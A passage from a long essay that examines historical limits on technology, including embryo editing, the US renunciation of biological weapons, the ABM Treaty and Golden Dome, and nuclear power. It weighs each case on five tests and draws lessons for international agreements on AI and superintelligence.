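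Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that medical need is small and that nobody has resolved the danger of eugenics and greater inequality. Even some enthusiasts agree about the medical need. Max Berry, who co-founded the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a conference in 2025 that editing embryos to cure disease had no real benefit, and claimed on a slide that heritable modification "is Only for Enhancement".

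For now I think the ban does more good than harm. Waiting is a great hardship for a small number of families, but those families would also be the first to suffer from an error that doctors could not detect before pregnancy. If doctors could reliably check the whole embryo, a ban with no exception for couples who have no other option would be difficult to justify.

### How it does on the five tests

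Heritable editing only partly meets the test of ability. People can make an edited child, but not reliably, and experts doubt that editing could do much for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes. It therefore also meets the test of temptation less clearly, because enhancement, the use with the largest potential market, is the furthest from working. In addition, $30 million is small compared with what investors put into AI.

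There is good evidence that this limit was a deliberate choice. Governments and scientists rejected heritable editing because they feared it would harm children and society, though part of that fear was that the technique is unreliable. The limit has held fairly well, with one known breach, but it has not yet been tested by a safe product that many parents want. For the reasons above, it probably does more good than harm.

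The ozone treaty limited a few large manufacturers, and the biologists who paused in 1974 were a small group who knew each other. Heritable editing needs no large factory, and many more laboratories and clinics might attempt it. The limit has still mostly held, partly because a business that sells edited babies has to find customers, and each child carries lasting evidence in their DNA. A government can prosecute a clinic that advertises, but it is much less likely to catch one that edits a single embryo for a couple who never tell anyone, since nobody checks newborns for edits.

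This is encouraging for limits on selling a dangerous AI capability, since a company can hardly sell one in secret, but less so for limits on using one internally. More people will also be able to build such capabilities as they become cheaper. One breach in several years may be tolerable for embryo editing but could be too many for superintelligence.

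## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

Governments can prosecute clinics that edit embryos, but nobody can prosecute a great power for building a weapon. A limit on its arsenal therefore has to depend on its own interests or on what its rivals do in return. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which use disease to attack people, animals or crops, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return.

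The United States gave up a working biological weapons programme. Meselson (2001), in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, counts about 250 buildings and 3,400 staff at the main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, by the end of the Second World War. A plant in Arkansas produced the agents from 1954, and the military ran a major series of tests in the Pacific in 1968. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, President Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work were producing results.

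Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warned on 25 November that biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including worldwide epidemics. He said the United States would dispose of its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as immunisation. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

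### Why Nixon asked for nothing in return

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the decision to April 1969, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected criticism of the programme, already fuelled by the Vietnam War, to grow.

Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the results in October. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation would also be slow, because the United States would need time to notice a biological attack, strike back, and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant. The staff set out four options.

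| Option | Staff's assessment | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all biological weapons, including lethal ones | Unacceptable political cost, highly doubtful value | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services |
| Keep only weapons that incapacitate | High political cost, of use only against poorly defended countries | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for both attack and defence | High political cost, doubtful value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
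| Research for defence only | Enough to meet the threat, with a very limited programme | Every other agency |

National Security Council minutes from 30 October, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asking why the United States would need germs if it was using nuclear weapons anyway. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, replied that it depended on how much one wanted to destroy. He also warned that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the country facing a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

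Earlier in the meeting, Kissinger asked whether a country could get biological weapons before it could get nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that it could. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and friend of Kissinger's, had been using this fact to argue against developing biological weapons since 1963. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls an officer at Fort Detrick telling him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason not to develop it. Only a few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, which suited the United States, and he reasoned that American research on a cheap alternative would help all the others get a strategic weapon without one.

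It is hard to tell how much this argument influenced Nixon. The staff summary mentions that almost any industrial nation could make the weapons, but its case for giving them up is based on their doubtful military value and their political drawbacks. Meselson calls the argument unbeatable, but he made it himself, so he is not a neutral witness. He also says that, according to Kissinger, Nixon cared about only one part of Meselson's later paper on toxins, a passage about the president's credibility.

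The government treated chemical weapons differently. Nixon's formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. Nixon promised that the United States would never use lethal chemicals first, but he kept a stockpile for retaliation. Officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless, but they could imagine using chemical weapons on a European battlefield, and they generally believed the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons. They therefore kept chemical weapons in the same year that they gave up biological ones, even though they faced the same rival.

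### Why Soviet weapons did not change the answer

In the earlier payoff table for two rivals, racing was the better reply to racing because a side that held back gave up its chance of the prize and still suffered any disaster. Biological weapons offered the United States hardly any prize. The United States could punish a Soviet germ attack with nuclear weapons, and using germs as well would add little to the punishment. A biological arsenal would not protect anyone from infection either. Vaccines and warning devices might, and the renunciation allowed work on both.

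Suppose the Soviet Union has biological weapons, and let V be what an American arsenal would add to American security. Let K be the arsenal's cost, including the political cost. Let H be the harm from a biological attack by some weaker country that learned from the American programme, and q the amount by which the programme raises the chance of that attack. The United States should then give up its arsenal if

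V < K + qH

Soviet cheating matters here only if it raises V, and it raises V very little while nuclear weapons can deter an attack. Even a small risk of spreading the technology can make the arsenal not worth having. If H is 1,000 times V, that happens once the arsenal raises the chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if it costs nothing.

This reasoning worked for a country that already had another deterrent. A country without nuclear weapons might see biological weapons as the cheapest deterrent available, so its V could be large. In his warning, Vannoy made a similar point about the United States, whose V would also rise if a treaty took away most of its nuclear arsenal. No such treaty followed, so his warning was never tested.

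### The 1972 convention

The American decision made a treaty easier to accept. At the October meeting, an official named William Cargo said verification was less of a problem if the United States would limit itself anyway. Richard Pedersen, another official, added that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever benefit it might bring. The United States would gain from each country that complied, and would be no worse off than without a treaty if a country cheated.

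Britain proposed a ban in August 1969, and only Canada had backed it by the time Nixon announced his support. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Meselson notes that it was the first worldwide treaty to prohibit an entire class of weapons. Members promise never to make, keep or obtain germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, justifies both the kind and the amount. They also give up the means of delivering germs or toxins as weapons.

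The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This wording covers germs nobody had thought of in 1972, but it makes checking difficult because an inspector can see what a building contains more easily than what the contents are for. American officials had already struggled with this distinction. Vannoy said researchers would have to make offensive weapons to test defences against them, while others thought they could draw the line at engineering and mass production.

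The Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory in this period, so insisting on inspections would probably have prevented a treaty. The convention has no inspectors and no organisation or budget of its own. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme. It soon set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as civilian pharmaceutical research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that about 60,000 people had worked on the whole programme. Even at half that size, it would have been far larger than wartime Fort Detrick. Meselson writes that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan never built up a stockpile but was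 ready to start production at short notice.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme during the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the official story plausible for years. In 1992 Meselson was finally able to take a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

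The outside world learned the programme's real extent from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued despite the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in principle to visit one another's military biology sites, but by 2001 talks on the visits had broken down and several Russian sites were still closed to foreigners.

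Former Soviet officials said they had believed the American renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret programme. They had some grounds for suspicion. A Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order, and some American defensive research remained secret. The belief was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the Soviet programme.

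Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had worried from the start that others would not believe the American renunciation, and he wanted good publicity for the destruction of the stocks. Publicity did not convince the Soviet Union. Letting Soviet experts inspect American laboratories might have worked better. The renunciation served American interests even without Soviet trust, but it was unlikely to persuade the Soviet Union to hold back unless Soviet leaders believed it.

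### Did the ban fail?

The Biological Weapons Convention failed as a bargain with the Soviet Union, which signed it and then cheated for almost two decades on a larger scale than any country had before. Neither the treaty nor foreign intelligence stopped the cheating. Other countries cheated too. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq built biological weapons after signing the convention but before ratifying it.

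But the cheating gained the Soviet Union very little. It never used the weapons against the United States, and there is no sign that they won it any concession. An American arsenal would not have prevented the deaths at Sverdlovsk, and it might have led the Soviet Union to expand its programme, which was driven partly by fear of a hidden American one. Keeping its promise therefore does not seem to have made the United States less safe.

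It is less clear whether the treaty restrained other countries. It had 143 members in 2001 and has nearly 190 now, and most are not known to have tried to develop a biological weapon. But armies rarely used such weapons before 1972 either. The only modern use that Meselson accepted was by Japan in Manchuria, decades before the treaty. Many governments may have decided against biological weapons for the reason Nixon's advisers gave, that they were not much use. Meselson told Statecraft that it was very difficult to say whether more countries would have built them without the treaty.

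The history therefore supports the American decision better than it supports the convention. If biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, the decision was right even though the Soviets cheated. The convention depended on other countries keeping their word but included no way to check whether they did.

### The attempt to add inspectors

In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. They had a model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had carried out nearly 700 inspections in roughly its first three years. Meselson reports that members generally agreed that they should declare certain laboratories and factories, and that any member should be able to request an investigation of a suspected breach. They disagreed about whether inspectors should also make random visits to the declared sites.

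In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the protocol, and the talks collapsed. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that the protocol would put defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk. Meselson blames the American drug industry's trade association. He says it assumed that inspections would be harmful without asking the companies, and that Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him Merck would have welcomed them. Merck was only one company, however, and the government may also have had secret projects of its own to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that officials had worried that some secret American defence projects might break the treaty.

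The objection about verification sets a very high standard. If each visit had a 10% chance of exposing a forbidden programme, ten independent visits would together have a 65% chance, which might be enough to deter a government that feared exposure. But inspectors can't visit an undeclared site that nobody suspects.

Twenty-five years later there is still no protocol. Members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, and it was meeting in Geneva in December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He also said that AI and other advances were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons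 Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must cover these AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

### What the case is worth as evidence

The American renunciation does better on the test of ability than any limit on mirror bacteria or edited babies, because the United States had a factory and finished weapons. It does much worse on the test of temptation, because almost nobody in the government except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons, and Vannoy admitted that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal ones.

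The American limit only partly passes the test of choice, since officials rejected the weapons mainly because they were of little use. But their harm was one reason for this, because an uncontrollable epidemic might spread back to the country that started it. Apart from the CIA's stock, the American limit has lasted more than fifty years, while the Soviet Union broke the convention from the beginning. The net benefit to the United States was probably large, because it gave up little to avoid helping a cheap weapon spread.

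The Soviet deception is a serious warning for anyone planning a limit on AI. Tens of thousands of people worked on a forbidden programme, and nobody could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory by satellite. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, but it would need large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which data centre inspectors could look for.

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons also applies to some AI capabilities. If a leading country develops AI that can help amateurs make weapons, and others can copy it cheaply, it may arm its weakest enemies through its own research. It would then have reason to hold back even if its main rival continued.

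The argument is much weaker for AI in general. Biological weapons were useful, if at all, only in a war, whereas companies and armies can use better AI every day. A government that gave up advanced AI would lose something it wanted, and nuclear weapons would not replace it.

The United States could also tolerate Soviet cheating because a biological arsenal does most of its harm when someone decides to use it, and the threat of nuclear retaliation could deter them. No threat of retaliation can deter a loss of control over AI, because the developer does not intend it. If a rival secretly built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the country that had kept its promise could suffer as much as the rival.

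## Missile defences: rivals agree to stay vulnerable

In May 1972, about six weeks after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Each country could check the other's compliance from space. Many people in both governments wanted these weapons, and the Soviet Union had already started building them around Moscow, but the two enemies agreed to leave most of their own people undefended.

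### How a defence can make its owner less safe

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after a surprise attack. US defence secretary Robert McNamara used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing such an attack (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). A country has a "first-strike capability" if it can destroy the other side's means of retaliating.

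Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and each believes it can deter the other if 100 of its own warheads would land in retaliation. A surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's warheads, but the remaining 200 are enough, so neither side attacks.

Now one side buys 150 interceptors for $20 million each, or $3 billion in total, and each interceptor can stop one warhead. If the rival fires all 1,000 of its warheads, 850 still land. But if the owner of the interceptors attacks first, the rival can fire back only 200 warheads, and only 50 land. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that strikes first, and the rival has lost its deterrent even if the owner only wanted to protect its cities. In a crisis, the rival might fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

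The rival can fix this by putting 50 more warheads on submarines, where a surprise attack can't reach them. If each warhead costs $10 million, the rival spends $500 million to cancel out a $3 billion defence.

The rival may well buy more than 50, because submarines take years to build and it doesn't know how many interceptors it will eventually face. If it prepares for 400 interceptors, it needs 500 surviving warheads, so it buys 300 more. If the owner then stops at 150 interceptors, it will have spent $3 billion and be in more danger, because 350 warheads would land in retaliation, compared with 200 before anyone built a defence.

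### McNamara's estimates

By late 1966 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, a system that would attack warheads in space and again as they neared a city. Congress had provided about $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara opposed a heavy defence of cities. When he and the chiefs met President Johnson in Texas that December, missile defence was one of five major issues they had not settled, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966).

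*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* estimated how many Americans would die in a Soviet first strike in 1976.

| Cities with close-in defences | Cost to build | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Extra Soviet missiles in response | Deaths after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – | 100 million |
| 25 | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 200 | 90 million |
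| 50 | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 650 | 75 million |

He concluded that the Soviet response would cancel any meaningful reduction in damage. His figures don't fully support this, since the larger defence would still have saved 25 million lives. But they depend on the interceptors working well, and he expected the final cost to be 50 to 100% higher. Nobody knew whether the radars could distinguish warheads from decoys or see through the effects of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

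The memo also shows that adding missiles was not always cheaper than adding defences. The relative cost depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, they could offset each dollar of American defence with 25 cents of missiles. At 44 million they would have to spend a dollar, and at 66 million $1.67. McNamara's case therefore depended on Soviet determination to keep a deterrent as well as on the relative cost.

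The evidence for such determination was good, because the United States was already doing what he expected the Soviets to do. It was developing missiles that carried several warheads each, partly in case the Soviets built a nationwide defence, and it had spent $1.2 billion on decoys and other devices for getting past interceptors. *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967) records the argument that countries tend to overbuild when they face a defence, as the United States had done with its bombers in response to Soviet anti-aircraft weapons.

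If McNamara was right, the United States should have refused to build a heavy defence whatever the Soviet Union did. It still had reason to want a treaty, because without one it would keep buying missiles to overcome a future Soviet defence. A treaty would also make restraint easier to justify to the American public. McNamara expected most Americans' first reaction to the Soviets building a defence to be that they should have one too.

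### The Soviet Union changes its mind

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first thought the American argument was immoral. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records him telling British ministers in February 1967 that it was "obscurantism and misanthropy" to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. He accepted that defences were costly and that they encouraged the other side to build more missiles. But he thought that countries could live in peace if they all perfected their defences, and that if they gave up defences, they would spend the money on offensive weapons.

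In June, McNamara explained his reasoning to Kosygin over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused". Benjamin Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, reports that Kosygin was still shocked by the cost comparison but would agree if the talks covered offensive weapons too. Johnson replied he had always meant both. Kosygin then said the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

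In September 1967 McNamara warned publicly of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a thin missile defence against China. Time magazine quoted a RAND expert who saw the decision as mainly diplomatic, because it gave the United States something to bargain with.

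The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed talks until November 1969. By then the Soviet government was willing to limit defences, and historians give several reasons. Soviet engineers had struggled with the Moscow system and had built only part of it. Soviet scientists who met American colleagues at private conferences had brought home the argument for limiting defences. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, so a limit on both kinds of weapon would no longer leave it behind. In 1969 the US Senate also approved a larger American defence by the narrowest possible margin, which gave Soviet leaders an American programme to stop through talks. It is hard to say which reason mattered most. The last is awkward for supporters of restraint, since it suggests that the threat of building a defence helped bring about a limit on defences.

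The two sides then swapped positions. Soviet negotiators proposed a treaty on defences alone, and the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. The two sides eventually signed two agreements on the same day. The ABM Treaty had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited the number of missile launchers for five years, and the State Department (1972) described it as limited in scope and time. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, an omission that later proved important.

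### The terms

The treaty banned nationwide missile defences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which gives the text with an official commentary, each side could defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. In 1974 the two sides agreed to reduce this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site within months of finishing it.

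A hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by more than a thousand missiles, but a country might have expanded them into a nationwide defence. The treaty therefore also limited radars. A factory can make interceptors out of sight, but a large radar takes years to build and is easy to photograph, so a rival could detect preparations for a nationwide defence early. Around a capital, radars had to fit into six circles no more than three kilometres wide. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

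Other rules slowed the technology itself. Neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The same ban covered launchers that reloaded rapidly or fired several interceptors at once. The two sides also could not give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. Either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

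### Satellites and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The treaty had no inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own "national technical means", mainly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. The two sides took their suspicions to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private.

In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans thought it looked just like the early-warning radars the Soviets were building elsewhere, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it almost certainly violated the treaty.

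The commission did not resolve the dispute. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen walk through the unfinished building. They found poor workmanship and thought the radar was very unlikely to be meant for guiding interceptors. Construction stopped the next month on the government's orders. In 1988 the United States said it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar was a violation, and the government agreed to demolish it.

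The Soviet military wanted to fill a gap in its early-warning coverage, and it breached the treaty because building the radar legally, on the frozen, remote coast, would have cost much more. The Soviet Union gained nothing from the breach because the radar never operated.

The admission took six years, but satellites had found the radar before it was finished. Their images could not show what it was for. The treaty's drafters had largely avoided this problem by writing a rule about where a radar stood and which way it faced, both of which a photograph can show. Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, depends on a laboratory's purpose.

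### The treaty's end, and Golden Dome

In 1983, the year satellites found the radar, President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless. Its designers imagined lasers and interceptors in space. In 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of defences based on new physical principles. Many senators rejected this reading, and Congress paid only for tests that the stricter reading allowed. The United States spent about $30 billion over a decade without deploying a defence. At a summit in 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused to accept deep cuts in missiles unless the research stayed in the laboratory, but he later dropped the condition.

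In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, mainly because he wanted a defence against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and construction began in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

Russia's response was mild at first. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and Russia abandoned an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the two countries had just agreed to reduce their deployed warheads. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) points out that in 2018 Putin announced a set of new weapons designed to get past defences and described them as a direct response to the withdrawal. Putin had an obvious motive for blaming the United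 States, and one of the weapons grew out of a Soviet project from the 1980s. But that project was partly a reply to Reagan's programme, so it still supports the idea that building defences leads rivals to develop new offensive weapons.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, is meant only to stop attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technologies. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the general in charge puts his programme at $185 billion over ten years. Twelve companies have passed ground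 tests for space-based interceptors, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have forbidden, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

A lack of money may limit Golden Dome before any treaty does. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that senators from Trump's own party led the cut. The programme's deputy director said a stopgap federal budget is not slowing the work for now, which is running on money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

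Russia and China jointly called the plan deeply destabilising in May 2025. China is expanding its arsenal, though it has other reasons for this. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, so Russia could quickly add warheads to existing missiles. Lamb and Grego argue that even a defence that doesn't work will provoke rivals to expand their arsenals, because they plan for what it might become.

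In November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, declared that a nuclear war should never be fought, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The summary in *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions no limit on missile defence.

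### Did it save money or forbid something useful?

Supporters credit the treaty with keeping the peace cheaply. McNamara thought a defence against the Soviet Union, once started, would cost about $40 billion over ten years, when the annual American defence budget was less than twice that. The treaty saved both countries most of this expense. It also made later cuts in missiles easier, because neither country needed many extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

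But the treaty failed in one of its stated aims, to stop the race in offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had far more of them than in 1972. Both had developed missiles with several warheads partly to beat defences, and they kept deploying these missiles after the treaty had ruled out nationwide defences. No one can show that the treaty prevented a war either, since deterrence had held for years without it.

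Critics say the treaty left people defenceless against threats that a modest system could have handled. McNamara's memo gives them some support. He estimated that a light defence costing about $4 billion could cut American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from ten million to one million. It would also give strong protection against a missile launched by accident. The treaty ruled out such a defence because it would have covered the whole country. North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, much as supporters of the withdrawal feared.

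This criticism is strongest for the treaty's last years. In the 1970s and 1980s the technology was so poor that neither side lost much by accepting the ban, and even now the system in Alaska and California has hit its target in just over half of its tests. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that an effective defence against long-range missiles is still out of reach. By 2001, though, a few dozen interceptors meant to stop North Korean missiles posed little threat to Russia's thousands of warheads. Amending the treaty to allow them might have been better than keeping it unchanged or ending it, but Russia had refused American requests to do so.

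### The five tests, and what carries over to AI

The ABM Treaty passes the test of temptation better than the earlier cases, because generals, legislators and much of the public wanted a defence and no other weapon could do the same job. It only partly passes the test of ability, because both countries could build interceptors but neither could stop a heavy attack. Its result on the test of choice is weaker for the same reason. Officials feared what a defence would provoke, but it was also easier to give up something that might not work. The limit lasted thirty years between enemies, with one serious breach, and ended when one side no longer thought it worthwhile. It probably did more good than harm, at least until the 1990s.

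This is among the most encouraging cases for an agreement on AI, because two enemies gave up something they valued without trusting each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many point out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is software, changes quickly and is built mostly by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful if it supplies concepts or shows what won't work.

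A capability can harm its owner through the response it provokes. Katzke and Futerman, for example, warn that a race to superintelligence invites attack. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a proposal included in Hatz's review, argue that the threat of sabotage could deter a country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. But the argument holds only if rivals can respond in time. The Soviet Union could answer interceptors with more missiles over several years. If a superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage within weeks, the owner might expect no effective response and therefore not be deterred.

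Limits on AI are also harder to check. The ABM Treaty limited objects the size of buildings, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. Several of the works Hatz reviewed therefore suggest monitoring specialised chips, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. But chips give off no radiation, and a trained model can be copied to other computers. One possible lesson from the treaty's rule about radars is to limit features that outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips at a site, so that a breach can be proved without agreement on the owner's purpose.

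The ABM Treaty also had only two parties, both governments, and each already knew the other could destroy it. One study in Hatz's review argues that the great powers won't agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable situation would look like. The Soviet Union signed the treaty five years after Kosygin called the American case misanthropy, and AI developers may not have five years.

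## Nuclear power and supersonic flight: limits that may have cost more than they saved

Unlike the ABM Treaty, limits on nuclear power may have done more harm than good for most of their history. They are the best example for people who oppose limits on AI, because several rich countries held back a valuable technology for decades and burned more coal and gas as a result. *The axis of US decline*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, groups opposition to nuclear power with opposition to AI as things that hold the US back.

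A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water and drives a turbine. It emits no smoke and almost no carbon dioxide. But the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. The plants also produce long-lived waste, and some of the technology can help a country make nuclear weapons.

### How the building stopped

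American opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, such as the one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and grew into national organisations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, finds that these organisations never defeated the technology in national politics. It gives more weight to safety rules, which multiplied in the 1970s. The number of official guides on designing and building reactors rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

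In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people living nearby received less radiation, on average, than people get from natural sources in two days. Regulators tightened the rules again anyway. Between 1980 and 1984, electricity companies abandoned 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident, and the government licensed no new plants for about 30 years.

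Italy gave up nuclear power following a 1987 referendum, held a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Between 70 and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on three technical questions, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, but it wanted to build new reactors, so it had reason to choose a high figure. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected its plans.

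That second vote came after a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The accident also changed German policy. A government that included the Green Party had arranged to close all reactors by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had later postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 Germans protested and Merkel restored the 2022 deadline. Eight of the 17 reactors closed in 2011 and the last ones in April 2023.

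### Policy or cost?

Policy clearly caused the German closures, because no owner would have shut these plants to save money. Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a finished plant is cheap to run. In a 2020 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha assumed a running cost of about $10 per megawatt-hour, while German electricity sold for about $71 in 2010.

The American halt is harder to explain. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when companies repeated a standard design. For one common design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision.

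Regulation caused some of the rise in nuclear plant costs. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Regulators often changed the rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. But builders also managed their sites badly. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools, which had little to do with safety, accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

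IFP also says that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase after 1976, citing Eash-Gates and colleagues. But their figure covers only the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, which makes up 3 or 4% of a plant's cost, and it counts only direct interference by safety staff on site. The share for whole plants could be higher or lower.

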